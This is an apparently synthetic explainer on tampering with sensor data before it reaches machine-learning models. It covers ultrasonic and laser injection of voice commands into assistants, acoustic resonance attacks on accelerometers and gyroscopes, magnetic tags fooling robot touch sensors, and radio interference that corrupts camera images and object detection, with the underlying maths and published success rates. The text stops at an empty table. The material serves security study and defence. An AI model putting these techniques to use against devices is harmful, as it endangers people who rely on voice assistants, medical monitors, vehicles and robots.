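# Hardware and Wireless Tampering with Sensor Data Before It Reaches a Machine-Learning Model

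## What lies between a physical event and a model's input?

Sensor data tampering means deliberately falsifying a device's readings of the physical world. Phones, watches, cameras, cars and medical monitors feed these readings to machine-learning models, which use them to determine, for example, whether a person has fallen or a shape is a pedestrian. An attacker who changes the readings before they reach the model can change its output without altering the model. Researchers have done this with sound, lasers, radio waves, counterfeit transmissions and altered hardware.

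The sensor pipeline is the chain of hardware and software that turns a physical event into the numbers a model receives. Moving the model closer to the sensor shortens this chain but does not remove it. Developers increasingly run models on phones, wearables and small connected devices for privacy, speed and bandwidth, according to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of 71 works (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026). Data that never leave the device are safer from network attacks, but they still come in through a sensor.

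Fall detection is a convenient example because the pipeline is fairly simple and missed falls and false alarms are both harmful. *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks* (Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that falls kill 684,000 people a year. The danger grows with the time a person spends on the floor before help comes. A missed fall prolongs that time, and repeated false alarms lead people to ignore the device.

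### One reading, from the waist to the alarm

Suppose an older man wearing a small accelerometer at his waist trips on a rug. The jolt shifts a tiny mass that hangs on springs inside the chip. This changes an electrical capacitance, which a circuit converts into a voltage. The mass and its circuit are the transducer, the part of a sensor that turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal. *WALNUT*, a 2017 study of such chips by Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, combines Newton's second law, F = ma, with Hooke's law for springs, F = −kd, to get a = −kd/m, where d is the displacement of the mass, k the stiffness of the springs and m the mass. So the chip measures displacement, and the acceleration inferred from it is reliable only if acceleration is what moved the mass.

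The sensor's voltage is weak, so an amplifier enlarges it. Every amplifier has an upper and a lower limit, and it flattens the peaks of any signal that exceeds them. A low-pass filter then removes rapid fluctuations, because the analog-to-digital converter (ADC), which turns the voltage into numbers, samples it only at fixed moments. Any oscillation faster than half the sampling rate, or 50 oscillations a second at 100 samples a second, can appear in the numbers as a slower movement that never took place. No real filter removes everything above its limit, and the ADC converts whatever remains.

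The numbers then wait in the chip's registers, or in a small queue, until a processor fetches them over a wired bus, often of a type called I2C. *SentryBus* (More, Batista and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary sensor neither starts a transfer nor controls when the processor reads it. The processor sends an address, requests a register, and receives bytes. Firmware, the device's built-in software, converts the bytes into units of g, the acceleration of gravity. The firmware accepts the bytes if they come from the expected address, in the expected number and at about the expected time, although none of this proves which chip sent them or when it took the measurement. The queue also makes timing unreliable evidence, since a sample that someone has held back or replayed can look like ordinary buffering.

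On a phone, the readings then pass through several layers of software. Android's *Sensor stack* documentation lists an optional low-power sensor hub, a driver, a hardware abstraction layer (a standard interface to the manufacturer's code), a framework that serves several apps at once, and finally the app. Each layer communicates only with its neighbours. An app can request 100 readings a second and accept a delay of up to one second, but if another app has requested a faster rate, both apps get the faster one. Software therefore has to check the timestamps to know whether 300 readings cover three seconds. Apps cannot send data down to the sensor or its driver. This keeps one app from spoiling another's readings, but it also prevents an app that has reason to doubt a reading from testing the chip itself.

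The next step may be a wireless link, but not every system has one. *MicroNAS* (2025) describes a search for fall-detection models small enough for a microcontroller with 320 kilobytes of working memory, so that the wearable can do all the processing itself. *MECKD* (2025) instead spreads fall detection over several layers of computers near the edge of the network. Where there is a link, the receiver can check that a message has the right format, destination and interval. A message with a falsified reading passes all three checks, because the reading was falsified before the device composed the message.

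Preprocessing turns the stream into the model's input. Aderinola and colleagues first combine the three axes into one magnitude, M = √(x² + y² + z²), which is less sensitive to how the device sits on the body. They then cut the stream into three-second windows of 300 samples that advance one second at a time. In one of the methods they compare, a program reduces each window to five symbols, three for the level of motion in successive seconds and two for the strength of the impact. A peak below 1.8 g counts as low and is typical of walking. A peak between 1.8 and 2.5 g counts as medium, as on stairs, and one above 2.5 g counts as high, the range of hard impacts and falls. The model uses these symbols to estimate the probability of a fall, and the device raises an alarm if the probability passes a threshold.

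These steps can amplify or suppress the effect of a small false reading. When a person stands still, the sensor reads 1 g on the vertical axis and 0 on the others, so M is 1 g. Adding a false 2.5 g on a sideways axis for one sample raises M to √(1 + 6.25), about 2.7 g, which is enough to move the impact symbol from low to high. That may not be enough to trigger an alarm, because the model also uses the shape of the motion over the whole window. In *MECKD*, the program finds the largest magnitude in the signal and cuts its window around that point, so a false peak would determine which stretch of the signal reaches the model.

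Cars have longer pipelines with the same dependence. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a systematization of attacks on vehicle perception, describes each module's reliance on the correctness of the previous module's output as a critical trust assumption. Cryptography can secure the digital parts of such a chain fairly well, but it can't protect the initial physical measurement. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2020) argues that there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself.

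### Who can reach the pipeline, and what they want

How much an attacker can change depends largely on how close they can get. Most attacks in the literature fit into four levels of access.

An attacker *at a distance* never touches the device. Trippel and colleagues assume such an attacker, but one who can buy and study another device of the same model. The attacker need not be in the room, and can use a web page or an email attachment to get the owner to play a doctored music file. In one demonstration, they used music from a phone's own speaker to control the phone's accelerometer, and with it an app that steered a toy car.

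An attacker *on a shared cable or radio channel* has an indirect connection. A charging phone shares wiring with the other sockets on the same power strip. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen report that Lopes Esteves and Kasmi injected voice commands into a charging phone through that wiring from up to ten metres away, using a half-watt source. A radio attack needs only a transmitter in range of a receiver that does not check who is sending. Researchers have set off a car's warning lights by forging the tyre-pressure readings that its wheels broadcast to the dashboard.

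*Brief physical contact* means a short time alone with the device. Trippel and colleagues call this a lunch-time attack and exclude it from their tests. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) lists the case of a mechanic with limited time to place a malicious device on the car. If such an attacker can reach the wires between a sensor and its processor, they might fit an interposer, which sits on the wires and can change the data they carry.

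The *supply chain* includes everyone who handles the parts or the finished product before the owner does. Someone in it could swap the sensor for another that responds at the same address, or add a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to a circuit that stays inactive until triggered. More and colleagues expect that a close enough substitute would leave no evidence at any digital point they could monitor. They infer this from how the bus works; they have built and measured their test bench but have not yet run controlled attack trials on it.

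| Point on the pipeline | How an attacker can act there | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Transducer | Sound or light that moves or excites it | At a distance |
| Amplifier, filter, ADC and the wires between them | Electromagnetic interference (EMI): unwanted voltage from radio waves or from disturbances on a cable | At a distance, or a shared cable |
| Wired bus | Interposer or substitute sensor | Brief contact, or the supply chain |
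| Driver and operating system | Malicious software that rewrites readings in memory | Control of the software |
| Wireless link | Counterfeit transmissions | A shared radio channel |
| Preprocessing and model | Changes to the stored input | Control of the software |

Attackers also have different goals, and Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) distinguish three in *SoK*, a survey of weaknesses in sensor hardware. An attacker may want to make data unavailable, for instance by overwhelming the man's accelerometer with noise so that no fall stands out. Another may want to falsify the data, so that the device reports a fall while he sits in his chair, or normal activity while he lies on the floor after falling. A third may want to spy, since the vibrations that motion sensors pick up can be enough to reconstruct nearby speech.

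The subject here is falsification, which is not sharply separate from the first goal. A model that receives noise still gets 300 numbers per window and computes a probability from them, so crude jamming can produce a confident wrong answer as well as no answer.

### In-band and out-of-band signals

Signal injection means aiming a physical signal at a device so that its sensor gives a false reading. Whether a better sensor would help depends on which of two kinds of signal is used.

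An *in-band* signal is of the kind and range that the designers meant the sensor to measure. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen give the example of a flame held to a temperature sensor. The sensor really is hot and its reading is correct, but the conclusion that the room is hot is false. An *out-of-band* signal is of another kind, or lies outside the intended range, but the sensor still responds to it. Trippel and colleagues used a five-dollar speaker to play sound at a stationary Fitbit fitness tracker, adding 3,000 steps an hour to its count.

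The hardware's response to an out-of-band signal is a defect, so improved hardware can in principle eliminate it. Counterfeit satellite-navigation signals and fake laser echoes are in-band signals, which exploit no defect. Both surveys of out-of-band attacks therefore exclude them, and a defence against one kind of signal may not stop the other.

### Adversarial examples, and three places to make a change

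Machine-learning research has its own account of falsified inputs, which is older than most of the work on sensors and uses different assumptions. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gives a wrong answer. In the usual notation

x* = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here x is the original input, which for the fall detector is a list of 300 magnitudes. The list δ holds the change to each magnitude, and x* is the input the model receives. The norm ‖δ‖ₚ expresses the overall size of these changes as a single number. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size that a robustness test or guarantee allows for.

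The value of p determines how the size of δ is measured. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, mentions three common choices in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. With p = ∞, the size is the largest change to any single number. With p = 2, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary distance extended to 300 dimensions. With p = 0, it is the count of numbers that changed.

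The choice of p determines which changes a budget covers. The false spike described earlier raised one magnitude from 1 g to about 2.7 g. Under p = 2, its size is 1.69, almost the same as the 1.73 of a faint ripple that shifts all 300 samples by 0.1 g, so a budget of 1.75 covers both. A budget of 0.1 g under p = ∞ covers only the ripple, and a budget of one sample under p = 0 covers only the spike.

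In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the source of much later work on robust training, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write that the budget, meaning the set of allowed changes, "formalizes the manipulative power of the adversary". A guarantee covers every change in this set and no others. In image recognition, researchers keep the set small so that a person would still see the original picture. It is hard to say what the equivalent limit would be for a stream of accelerations that no person looks at.

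The formula also doesn't show where δ was introduced, which can happen in three places. Research on cameras separates them most clearly. An attacker can change *the object in front of the sensor*. For example, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, and a classifier misread the signs even though the camera recorded the stickers correctly. An attacker can also change *the measurement* by aiming light, sound or radio waves at the camera. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studies radio interference that puts coloured strips across an image of an unaltered street. Finally, an attacker can change *the stored input*, pixel by pixel, after the camera has produced the image. For the fall detector, the equivalents would be shaking the device, playing sound at it, and overwriting the samples in memory.

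Changing the stored input gives an attacker by far the finest control, but it also requires the most access. Modas and colleagues note that such an attacker already has complete access to the system and the captured signal, and that researchers have mostly used such attacks to study and improve classifiers. An attacker with a loudspeaker lacks this access and cannot set an individual sample to a chosen value. The sensing mass, amplifier and filter all alter the sound's effect before it reaches the model, and the resulting δ may be cruder than a computed one and many times larger than ε.

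## How can sound, light or radio waves make a sensor report something false?

An outside signal falsifies a reading in two stages. It must first produce a voltage somewhere in the sensor. That voltage must then pass through the amplifier, filter and ADC and come out as numbers that resemble a measurement. *A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security* (Yan, Shin and colleagues, 2020) breaks both stages into basic steps and finds that a chain of five or fewer steps describes many attacks.

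In the second stage, some imperfection in the hardware has to turn a fast signal into a slow one. Ultrasound oscillates more than 20,000 times a second and radio waves often millions of times, but the fall detector's accelerometer outputs only 100 readings a second.

Xiao and colleagues divide out-of-band responses into two types. An *out-of-range* response is a component's response to the right kind of physical input at a strength or frequency outside the intended limits, such as ultrasound at a microphone. A *cross-field* response is what a different kind of physical input adds to the component's output, such as light at a microphone or sound at an accelerometer. One attack often involves both types because the definitions apply to single components. For example, sound causes a cross-field response in an accelerometer, and the resulting voltage is then out of range for the amplifier or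 the ADC.

### Signals that are too strong or too fast

The simplest out-of-range effect is saturation, in which a component flattens signals that exceed its limits. The material in a light sensor can free only so many electric charges, so a bright laser can hold the sensor's output at its maximum. In an amplifier, the supply voltage sets the limit.

Clipping distorts the shape of an oscillation, and it also shifts the average if the amplifier cuts off more of one side than the other. Suppose the accelerometer from the fall-detection example is at rest, with 1 g on its vertical axis, and its amplifier clips at 2 g. A false vibration of 2.5 g in each direction would swing the signal between −1.5 g and 3.5 g. The amplifier cuts off everything above 2 g, so the average falls from 1 g to about 0.64 g. The low-pass filter then removes the vibration, as it should, and leaves a steady but false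 reading of about 0.64 g.

Nonlinearity is subtler. Yu, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World*, write the ideal sensor as v(t) = α·s(t), where s is the physical signal, v the voltage and α the sensitivity. Twice the signal gives twice the voltage. Real sensors depart from this rule, and for a microphone a reasonable approximation is to add a squared term:

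output = A·s(t) + B·s(t)².

The squared term normally distorts a recording, but an attacker can use it to make the microphone record speech that nobody in the room hears.

Let m(t) be the waveform of a spoken command, scaled to stay between −1 and 1. The attacker uses it to vary the loudness of a steady ultrasonic tone, cos(ωt). This is amplitude modulation, the method of AM radio, and the transmitted sound is

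s(t) = (1 + m(t))·cos(ωt).

If the tone is high enough, every frequency in this sound lies above 20 kHz, the upper limit of human hearing. A perfectly linear microphone would turn it into a voltage with the same high frequencies, which the filter would remove. The squared term changes this. Since cos²(ωt) = ½ + ½·cos(2ωt),

B·s(t)² = (B/2)·(1 + m(t))² + (B/2)·(1 + m(t))²·cos(2ωt).

The second part oscillates around twice the ultrasonic frequency, so the filter removes it together with A·s(t). Expanding the first part shows what is left:

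B/2 + B·m(t) + (B/2)·m(t)².

The constant B/2 carries no sound. The middle term is the spoken command, which the filter can't remove because it now lies in the same frequency range as any other speech. The last term is a distortion, at most a tenth the size of the middle term if m(t) never exceeds 0.2.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, first tested a plain 2 kHz tone on a 20 kHz carrier and found the 2 kHz tone in the output of two types of microphone. They then compared recordings of a synthetic "Hey", one played aloud and one sent as ultrasound. The audible version scored 3.1 and the ultrasonic one 7.6 on a measure of distortion for which speech recognisers usually accept values below 8.

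The team tested 16 types of device, including phones, a smart speaker and a car, with seven speech recognition systems. They counted a success only if the recognised text matched the whole command. Every device except one phone accepted commands, at distances from a few centimetres to 1.75 metres, and that phone still responded to its wake word. Some assistants wake only to their owner's voice, but this only partly protects them. When the team trained one assistant on a synthetic voice and played it 89 others, 35 of them woke it.

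*Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017) reported success in every attempt on an Android phone at three metres and in 80% of attempts on an Amazon Echo at two metres. Turning up the volume extends the range, but only to a limited degree, because the attacker's own loudspeaker is also nonlinear. The loudspeaker emits the same B·m(t) term as sound in the audible range, and at higher volumes people nearby begin to hear the command. Roy and colleagues reduced this leakage by splitting the signal among 61 speakers, and reached about 7.6 metres.

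A squared term can also turn a steady oscillation into a constant. Without any modulation the input is a·cos(ωt), and squaring it gives

a²/2 + (a²/2)·cos(2ωt).

The filter removes the oscillating part and leaves an offset of B·a²/2. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen also give the formula for a component whose response includes higher powers, where only the even powers contribute to the offset. They add that the diodes protecting an ADC from static electricity can produce a similar shift by cutting off voltages below zero or above the supply voltage.

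Producing such an offset, which engineers call rectification, works well against slow sensors such as thermometers, whose circuits can average away rapid fluctuations but still keep the constant offset. Xiao and colleagues list an experiment in which radio waves reached the wires in front of a temperature sensor's amplifier, and the amplifier rectified them into a false reading. In the squared model, doubling the strength of the wave quadruples the error, so an attacker can set the size of the error by adjusting the power. Heat is a poor tool for attacking other sensors because it's hard to send over a distance or change quickly. The survey found no attack that used it as a cross-field signal.

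The last two out-of-range effects usually occur together. A simple low-pass filter with a 50 Hz cutoff still passes about 2% of a vibration at 2,502 Hz, which is enough for the ADC to register if the vibration is strong.

The ADC then samples it 100 times a second. Between one sample and the next, the vibration completes 25.02 cycles. The samples contain no trace of the 25 whole cycles, so each one appears to be only 0.02 of a cycle further on than the last. Fifty samples, or half a second, make up one apparent cycle, and the numbers describe a smooth movement at 2 Hz. This is aliasing. For a vibration of frequency f and a sampling rate fs,

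apparent frequency = |f − k·fs|,

where k is the whole number nearest to f/fs. Here that is |2,502 − 25 × 100| = 2.

People take roughly two steps a second when they walk, so a step counter could register this vibration as walking. Each three-second window of the fall detector would contain six cycles of the vibration. Software cannot filter it out by frequency after sampling without also discarding real movement at 2 Hz, because the two can produce identical samples.

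### Signals of another kind

Aliasing explains how a 2,502 Hz vibration could look like walking, but the sensing mass has to vibrate first. Ordinary sound barely moves it. However, the mass is on springs, so it has a natural frequency that depends on its size and the stiffness of the springs. Sound at that frequency causes mechanical resonance, in which the sound pushes in time with the mass's own motion and the movement builds up until the circuit measures it as acceleration.

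Accelerometers typically resonate at a few thousand hertz, which people can hear. Gyroscopes contain a mass that the chip keeps vibrating. When the device turns, the mass also moves sideways, and the size of that movement indicates how fast the device is turning. Most gyroscopes resonate above 19 kHz, which few adults can hear.

*Injected and Delivered* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes two earlier attacks that used sound. Son and colleagues showed that resonant sound could crash a drone by disturbing its gyroscope. In *WALNUT*, Trippel and colleagues then used clipping and aliasing to make a vibrating accelerometer report accelerations they chose. They worked under favourable conditions. For one type of attack, they used exposed chips wired to a circuit board, where they could access the sampling process and see the readings as they arrived. In the toy-car demonstration, they produced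 false readings in only one direction.

Radio attacks on sensors began earlier, and they rely on wires. A wire or circuit trace acts as an antenna even if it wasn't designed as one, and it receives best when it is about a quarter of a wavelength long. For a 10-centimetre wire, that corresponds to around 750 MHz. Attackers tune their transmitters to the wire's resonant frequency, where the wave transfers the most energy to the circuit, according to *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026). The induced voltage usually oscillates much too fast to be a plausible reading. In microphones, the amplifier solves this problem for the attacker, because the derivation for ultrasound also holds when cos(ωt) is a radio wave.

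In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) tested specially shaped radio signals, at varying power and distance, on sensors that measure signals of a few thousandths of a volt, which are especially easy to disturb. At one to two metres, they could insert false audio into consumer devices with microphones. At similar distances in open air, and with less than 10 watts, they made implantable cardiac devices withhold pacing pulses or deliver shocks. When they put the devices and their leads in salt water to imitate implantation in a body, the range shrank to about five centimetres.

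Sensors with very short conductors are harder to disrupt with radio waves. Accelerometers and other micromechanical chips have internal wiring measured in micrometres, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is why ordinary radio interference rarely works on them. A wavelength that matched such short wiring would be closer to infrared light than to radio.

Touchscreens, by contrast, are large and full of conductors. The usual kind has a grid of electrodes, and a fingertip changes the charge they hold. An electromagnetic field can change it too, making the phone register a touch that never happened. Xiao and colleagues list experiments in which attackers radiated such a field at the screen and others in which they sent a disturbance along the power cable. The cable attacks work because no two paths through the circuit are perfectly alike. The disturbance therefore changes some voltages in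 the phone more than others, and the touch sensor measures the resulting difference.

Light can make a microphone report a sound that isn't there. A typical phone microphone contains a thin membrane next to a fixed plate, and a small chip that converts changes in the gap between them into a voltage. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) aimed a laser into the opening of such a microphone and varied its brightness in step with a 1 kHz tone. The microphone's output showed the same tone with no noticeable distortion, and it responded this way across the whole audible range.

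Two effects could have explained the signal. In the photoelectric effect, light striking the chip frees electric charges and causes a current. In the photoacoustic effect, light heats a material and makes it move. To tell them apart, the team opened a microphone and focused the laser on one part at a time. The signal was strongest when the light fell on the chip, where less than a tenth of a milliwatt saturated the output. After they covered the chip with opaque resin, light aimed there no longer produced a signal, but light on the membrane still did. They concluded that both parts respond to light and that the membrane probably vibrates.

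This left the size of each contribution unknown. Cyr, Sumaria and colleagues (2025), in *How Lasers Exploit Photoacoustic and Photoelectric Phenomena to Inject Signals*, measured it on eight commercial microphones, using lasers of several colours and a vacuum chamber. They distinguish three mechanisms: bending of the heated membrane, diffusion of heat, and current in the chip. How much each contributes depends on the wavelength, and infrared light acts mainly through the chip. A cover over the chip would therefore block only one of the three mechanisms. Barometers also have exposed membranes, and Xiao and colleagues count them among the vulnerable sensors.

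In their main test, Sugawara and colleagues used the laser to send spoken commands to 17 voice-controlled products. A device had to recognise four different commands correctly three times in a row. At close range, the most sensitive smart speaker needed 0.5 milliwatts of laser power and the least sensitive phone needed 60 milliwatts. A 5-milliwatt beam, the most a laser pointer emits,worked on two of the speakers from the far end of a 110-metre corridor when focused through a telephoto lens. Phones normally check that a command is in the owner's voice, so the team first trained them on the voice used in the laser commands. The phone results therefore apply to an attacker who already has a suitable recording or imitation of the owner.

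A cross-field signal can also be something other than a wave, such as a magnetic field. Some robots have touch sensors in which a small magnet sits in soft rubber above several magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields. Pressure on the rubber moves the magnet, and the sensor infers the force from the change in the field. If an outside magnetic field is present, the magnetometers measure the combined field correctly, but the sensor wrongly attributes the whole change to touch.

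To reduce false readings from stray magnetic fields, some sensors subtract one magnetometer's reading from its neighbour's. This works better against distant magnets than close ones because a magnet's field weakens with the cube of the distance. If two magnetometers are two millimetres apart and a stray magnet is 200 millimetres from the nearer one, its field differs by only about 3% between them, and subtraction removes almost all of it. If the magnet is four millimetres from one and six from the other, the field at the nearer one is more than three times as strong, and most of it remains after subtraction.

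*PhantomTac* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) exploited this with thin magnetic tags hidden under ordinary-looking stickers. The attacker puts a tag on an object the robot will handle and never touches the robot itself. The tags need no power and keep working after the attacker leaves. In a preliminary comparison, a pair of earbuds had a stronger field than the small test magnet, but only the magnet had a lasting effect on the better protected of two sensor brands.

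A single magnet produced a false force reading of about 4.2 newtons, above the 1.3 to 2 newtons at which the robot arm in the main experiment was supposed to stop tightening its grip. Tags that added force to the reading made the gripper stop too soon and drop the box, while tags that subtracted force made it keep closing and crush the box. Without a tag, all 20 trials went well. The tags that added force worked in more than 95% of trials when the grip was within eight millimetres of the expected position. In a second experiment, a falsely low reading made a humanoid robot push over a vase that it should only have touched.

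### Disturbing a reading and controlling it

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen distinguish coarse-grained attacks, which only disrupt measurements, from fine-grained attacks, which inject a precise waveform. An attacker can finely control what a microphone reports, because the squared term reproduces any m(t) and a laser's brightness can follow any recording. Rectification gives less control, because it produces an offset that the attacker can only make larger or smaller. A magnetic tag gives even less, because its designer chooses the false force in advance and cannot change it later.

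Resonance is the hardest effect for an attacker to exploit. The sound makes the gyroscope's sensing mass swing back and forth at the same frequency, so the false reading is positive as often as it is negative. Software usually calculates the direction a device is facing by adding up the gyroscope's readings over time, so the false rotations cancel out over a full cycle.

Small errors in the sensor's clock make its output harder to control. In the earlier example, a vibration of 2,502 Hz appeared as 2 Hz at a sampling rate of 100 Hz. If the rate drifts up to 100.08 Hz, 25 times the rate is exactly 2,502 Hz, and the false walking rhythm becomes a constant. The drift is less than a tenth of a percent, but it shifts the apparent frequency 25 times as far. Tu and colleagues show that, in general, when a vibration is near k times the sampling rate, a drift in the rate shifts the apparent frequency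 k times as far. They tracked one phone's gyroscope for three hours and found that the frequency they needed varied over a range of 10 Hz.

They developed two ways around these problems. The first is to play the sound loudly while the false reading points in the desired direction, and softly or not at all while it points the other way. If the sound is silent in the unwanted half of each cycle, every cycle adds a rotation of A/(πε), where A is the peak of the false turning rate and ε is its apparent frequency. A peak of one radian per second with a two-second cycle would add about 36 degrees per cycle.

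The second method alternates between two sound frequencies, one just below a multiple of the sampling rate and one just above it. The apparent wave runs forwards at one frequency and backwards at the other, so switching when the reading is about to change sign reverses its direction and keeps it on the same side of zero. Both halves of the cycle then add to the rotation, and the total grows twice as fast for the same peak.

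With the first method, a stationary phone recorded a turn of 1,008 degrees in about 25 seconds. With the second, another phone recorded 372 degrees in the same time, although its peak false reading was about a tenth as large.

An attacker needs to know the direction of the false reading to time the changes. Tu and colleagues inferred it from the device's behaviour, such as which way a scooter's motor turned, and adjusted the sound by hand. Of the 25 devices they tested, 23 responded to sound. They could control 17 of these, including self-balancing scooters, camera stabilisers and virtual-reality equipment. They had very limited control over two more and could only disrupt the other four. They tested the scooters with the wheels off the ground, so the results show that sound could drive the motors, but not what would happen with a rider on board.

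Even without such control, a disturbance can matter, depending on how the system uses the sensor's output. Xiao and colleagues report that flight controllers can withstand most false gyroscope oscillations faster than 5 Hz. They attribute this to closed-loop control, in which a system keeps correcting itself using sensor feedback, making it less sensitive to noise. A camera stabiliser, by contrast, may correct for a false oscillation and so shake the camera.

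Keeping a false reading in place is also hard with signal injection alone, according to *SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that the flaws behind such attacks are accidental, so they often differ between sensor models and even between versions of the same hardware. These difficulties are part of its argument that an attacker might prefer to build a weakness into the sensor beforehand. Magnetic tags can keep a false reading in place, but each design has to fit a particular sensor model.

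The experiments also differ in what the researchers counted as success, and only some of them involved a machine-learning model.

| Experiment | Signal and sensor | Effect on the reading | Output the researchers judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ghost Talk* | Radio waves at microphones and cardiac devices | False audio and false heart signals | Audio signal, pacing and shocks |
| *DolphinAttack* | Ultrasound at microphones | Control | Text from speech recognition models |
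| Song and Mittal | Ultrasound at microphones | Control | Response of voice assistants, which use such models |
| *WALNUT* | Sound at accelerometers | Control, partly on exposed chips | Sensor readings, a step count and a toy car |
| Tu and colleagues | Sound at gyroscopes and accelerometers | Control in 17 devices, little or none in 8 | Movement or display of the device |
| Sugawara and colleagues | Laser light at microphones | Control | Text from speech recognition models |
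| Touchscreen attacks in the survey by Xiao and colleagues | Radio waves, or a disturbance on a cable | Disruption in some cases, chosen touches in others | Touches registered by the phone |
| *PhantomTac* | Magnets at robots' touch sensors | Fixed false force | Actions of a controller with set force limits |

Speech recognition is an unusual case because the model correctly transcribes a clear command, and the error lies in assuming that a person in the room spoke it. The model still affects how easily the attack works. In the laser experiments, one smart speaker could run two companies' assistants on the same microphone, and one assistant needed six times as much laser power as the other. It also never recognised the word "laser", so the team had to drop one of the four commands. Xiao and colleagues note that commands injected by ultrasound do not easily pass a learned check of who is speaking.

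With motion sensors, it is harder to turn a false reading into a wrong classification. To fool a fall detector, an attacker would need to produce a signal that resembles an impact followed by stillness, or one that hides a real impact and stillness. The sound experiments produced steady offsets, slow waves and gradual rotations, which the researchers judged by their effects on step counts, motors and displays. They did not test whether a trained fall detector would classify any of these as a fall.

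## How does interference with a camera turn into a wrong detection?

Research on cameras goes further than research on motion sensors, because several teams have run trained models on disturbed images and counted the mistakes. The kinds of mistakes depend a good deal on how the camera builds an image.

### From light to a colour picture

An image sensor is a grid of photodiodes, often millions, each of which builds up electric charge in proportion to the light falling on it. A photodiode does not distinguish colours, so a tiny filter over each one lets through only red, green or blue light. In the most common layout, the Bayer pattern, every other row alternates red and green filters, and the rows between alternate green and blue. Each pixel therefore starts with one colour value instead of three.

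Phone and car cameras almost always use CMOS sensors, most of which expose their rows one after another. While one row collects light, the sensor converts the previous row into numbers and sends them over the camera link, the wired connection to the processor. Because these steps overlap, a single burst of interference can hit one row during readout and the next during exposure, according to *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*.

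The processor then corrects the black level. Heat makes a photodiode give a small reading even in complete darkness, so sensors include some photodiodes under an opaque cover, and the processor uses their readings to correct the rest of the picture. (Light never reaches these covered pixels, which makes them useful for detecting interference too.)

Next, software fills in each pixel's two missing colours from its neighbours, a step called demosaicing. The software identifies a value as red, green or blue purely by its position in the grid. The processor may then reduce noise, adjust the contrast and shrink the picture before a model receives it. *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues) describes a feedback loop in which software uses finished pictures to set the exposure of later ones, so a disturbance can affect frames after the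 one it hit.

### How radio waves paint strips across a picture

The cable between the sensor and the processor picks up radio waves like any other wire. It carries ones and zeros as voltages, and the receiver tells them apart by comparing each voltage with two thresholds. Zhang, Yang and colleagues explain in *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) that interference can push the voltage for a one into the range for a zero, or the reverse.

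Altered bits that reach the final image give some pixels the wrong brightness, so the picture looks speckled. Often the receiver rejects them first, because cameras commonly send a checksum, a short number calculated from the data that lets the receiver detect errors. In many commercial cameras, the receiver discards any row that fails the check and moves the following rows up to fill the gap.

Losing a row of pixels does more damage than wrong bits in that row would have done. A grey road might give raw values of 50 for red, 100 for green and 50 for blue, since sensors usually respond most strongly to green. The processor normally doubles red and blue, so all three come out at 100 and the road looks grey. If one row goes missing, every row below it moves up by one, and the red-green rows land where the green-blue rows should be. Demosaicing then takes the green values for red and blue, and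 the red and blue values for green. This gives 100 for red, 50 for green and 100 for blue, which the doubling turns into 200, 50 and 200, so the road below the missing row looks bright purple.

The colour stays wrong until another row goes missing. The rows below that one have moved up by two, which restores their correct colours, so the purple area ends there and forms a strip. Losing two neighbouring rows would produce no strip, which fits the observation by Zhang and colleagues that more strips appear when the lost rows are not consecutive. An attacker who can only make rows fail at fairly random moments will still fill the picture with strips, but has little control over where they appear.

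CCD sensors, an older type that survives mainly in scientific, industrial and military equipment, allow much finer control. A CMOS sensor has a measuring circuit in every pixel, whereas a CCD sensor passes the charge of all its pixels, one at a time, through a single amplifier and ADC. An attacker who varies a radio signal at the same rate can therefore add to individual pixels. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, write the brightness of a pixel as

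Y = α(Cₗ + Cₘ),

where Cₗ is the charge from real light, Cₘ the charge that the attacker adds and α the amplifier's gain. Cₘ cannot be negative, so the attacker can brighten a pixel but never darken one. The team injected a recognisable logo into an otherwise empty picture. They could not see the camera's output, however, and so could not line the logo up with the start of a frame. It landed off-centre, ran over into the next frame and came out in the wrong colours. That was still enough to disrupt a barcode reader.

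### Hidden, created and altered objects

An object detector draws boxes around objects in a picture and labels each one. Interference can *hide* an object, so that the detector misses a pedestrian. It can *create* one, so that the detector reports a truck on an empty road. It can also *alter* one, so that the detector labels a red traffic light as green.

Researchers measure the first effect mainly by recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, and the second by precision, the share of reported objects that are real. Mean average precision (mAP) combines the two across all object types and also accounts for how well the boxes fit.

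In the 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues put a camera on a bridge over a road where gates kept the traffic slow. They took 94 pairs of photographs, one without interference and one with it, as close together in time as they could. They added 85 pairs from an earlier experiment, in which researchers had photographed traffic scenes on a monitor. Their transmitting probe was about two centimetres from the camera's cable.

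They tested three detectors. YOLOv8 finds and labels objects in a single pass and is built for speed. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object, then classifies them. Co-DETR uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. As downloaded, all three did poorly even on clean photographs, with mAP scores between 16% and 32.4%, so the team trained them further on the clean photographs from the pairs.

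| Detector after further training | mAP without and with interference, for each set of photographs | Objects hidden in the street photographs | Objects created in the street photographs | Street photographs with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
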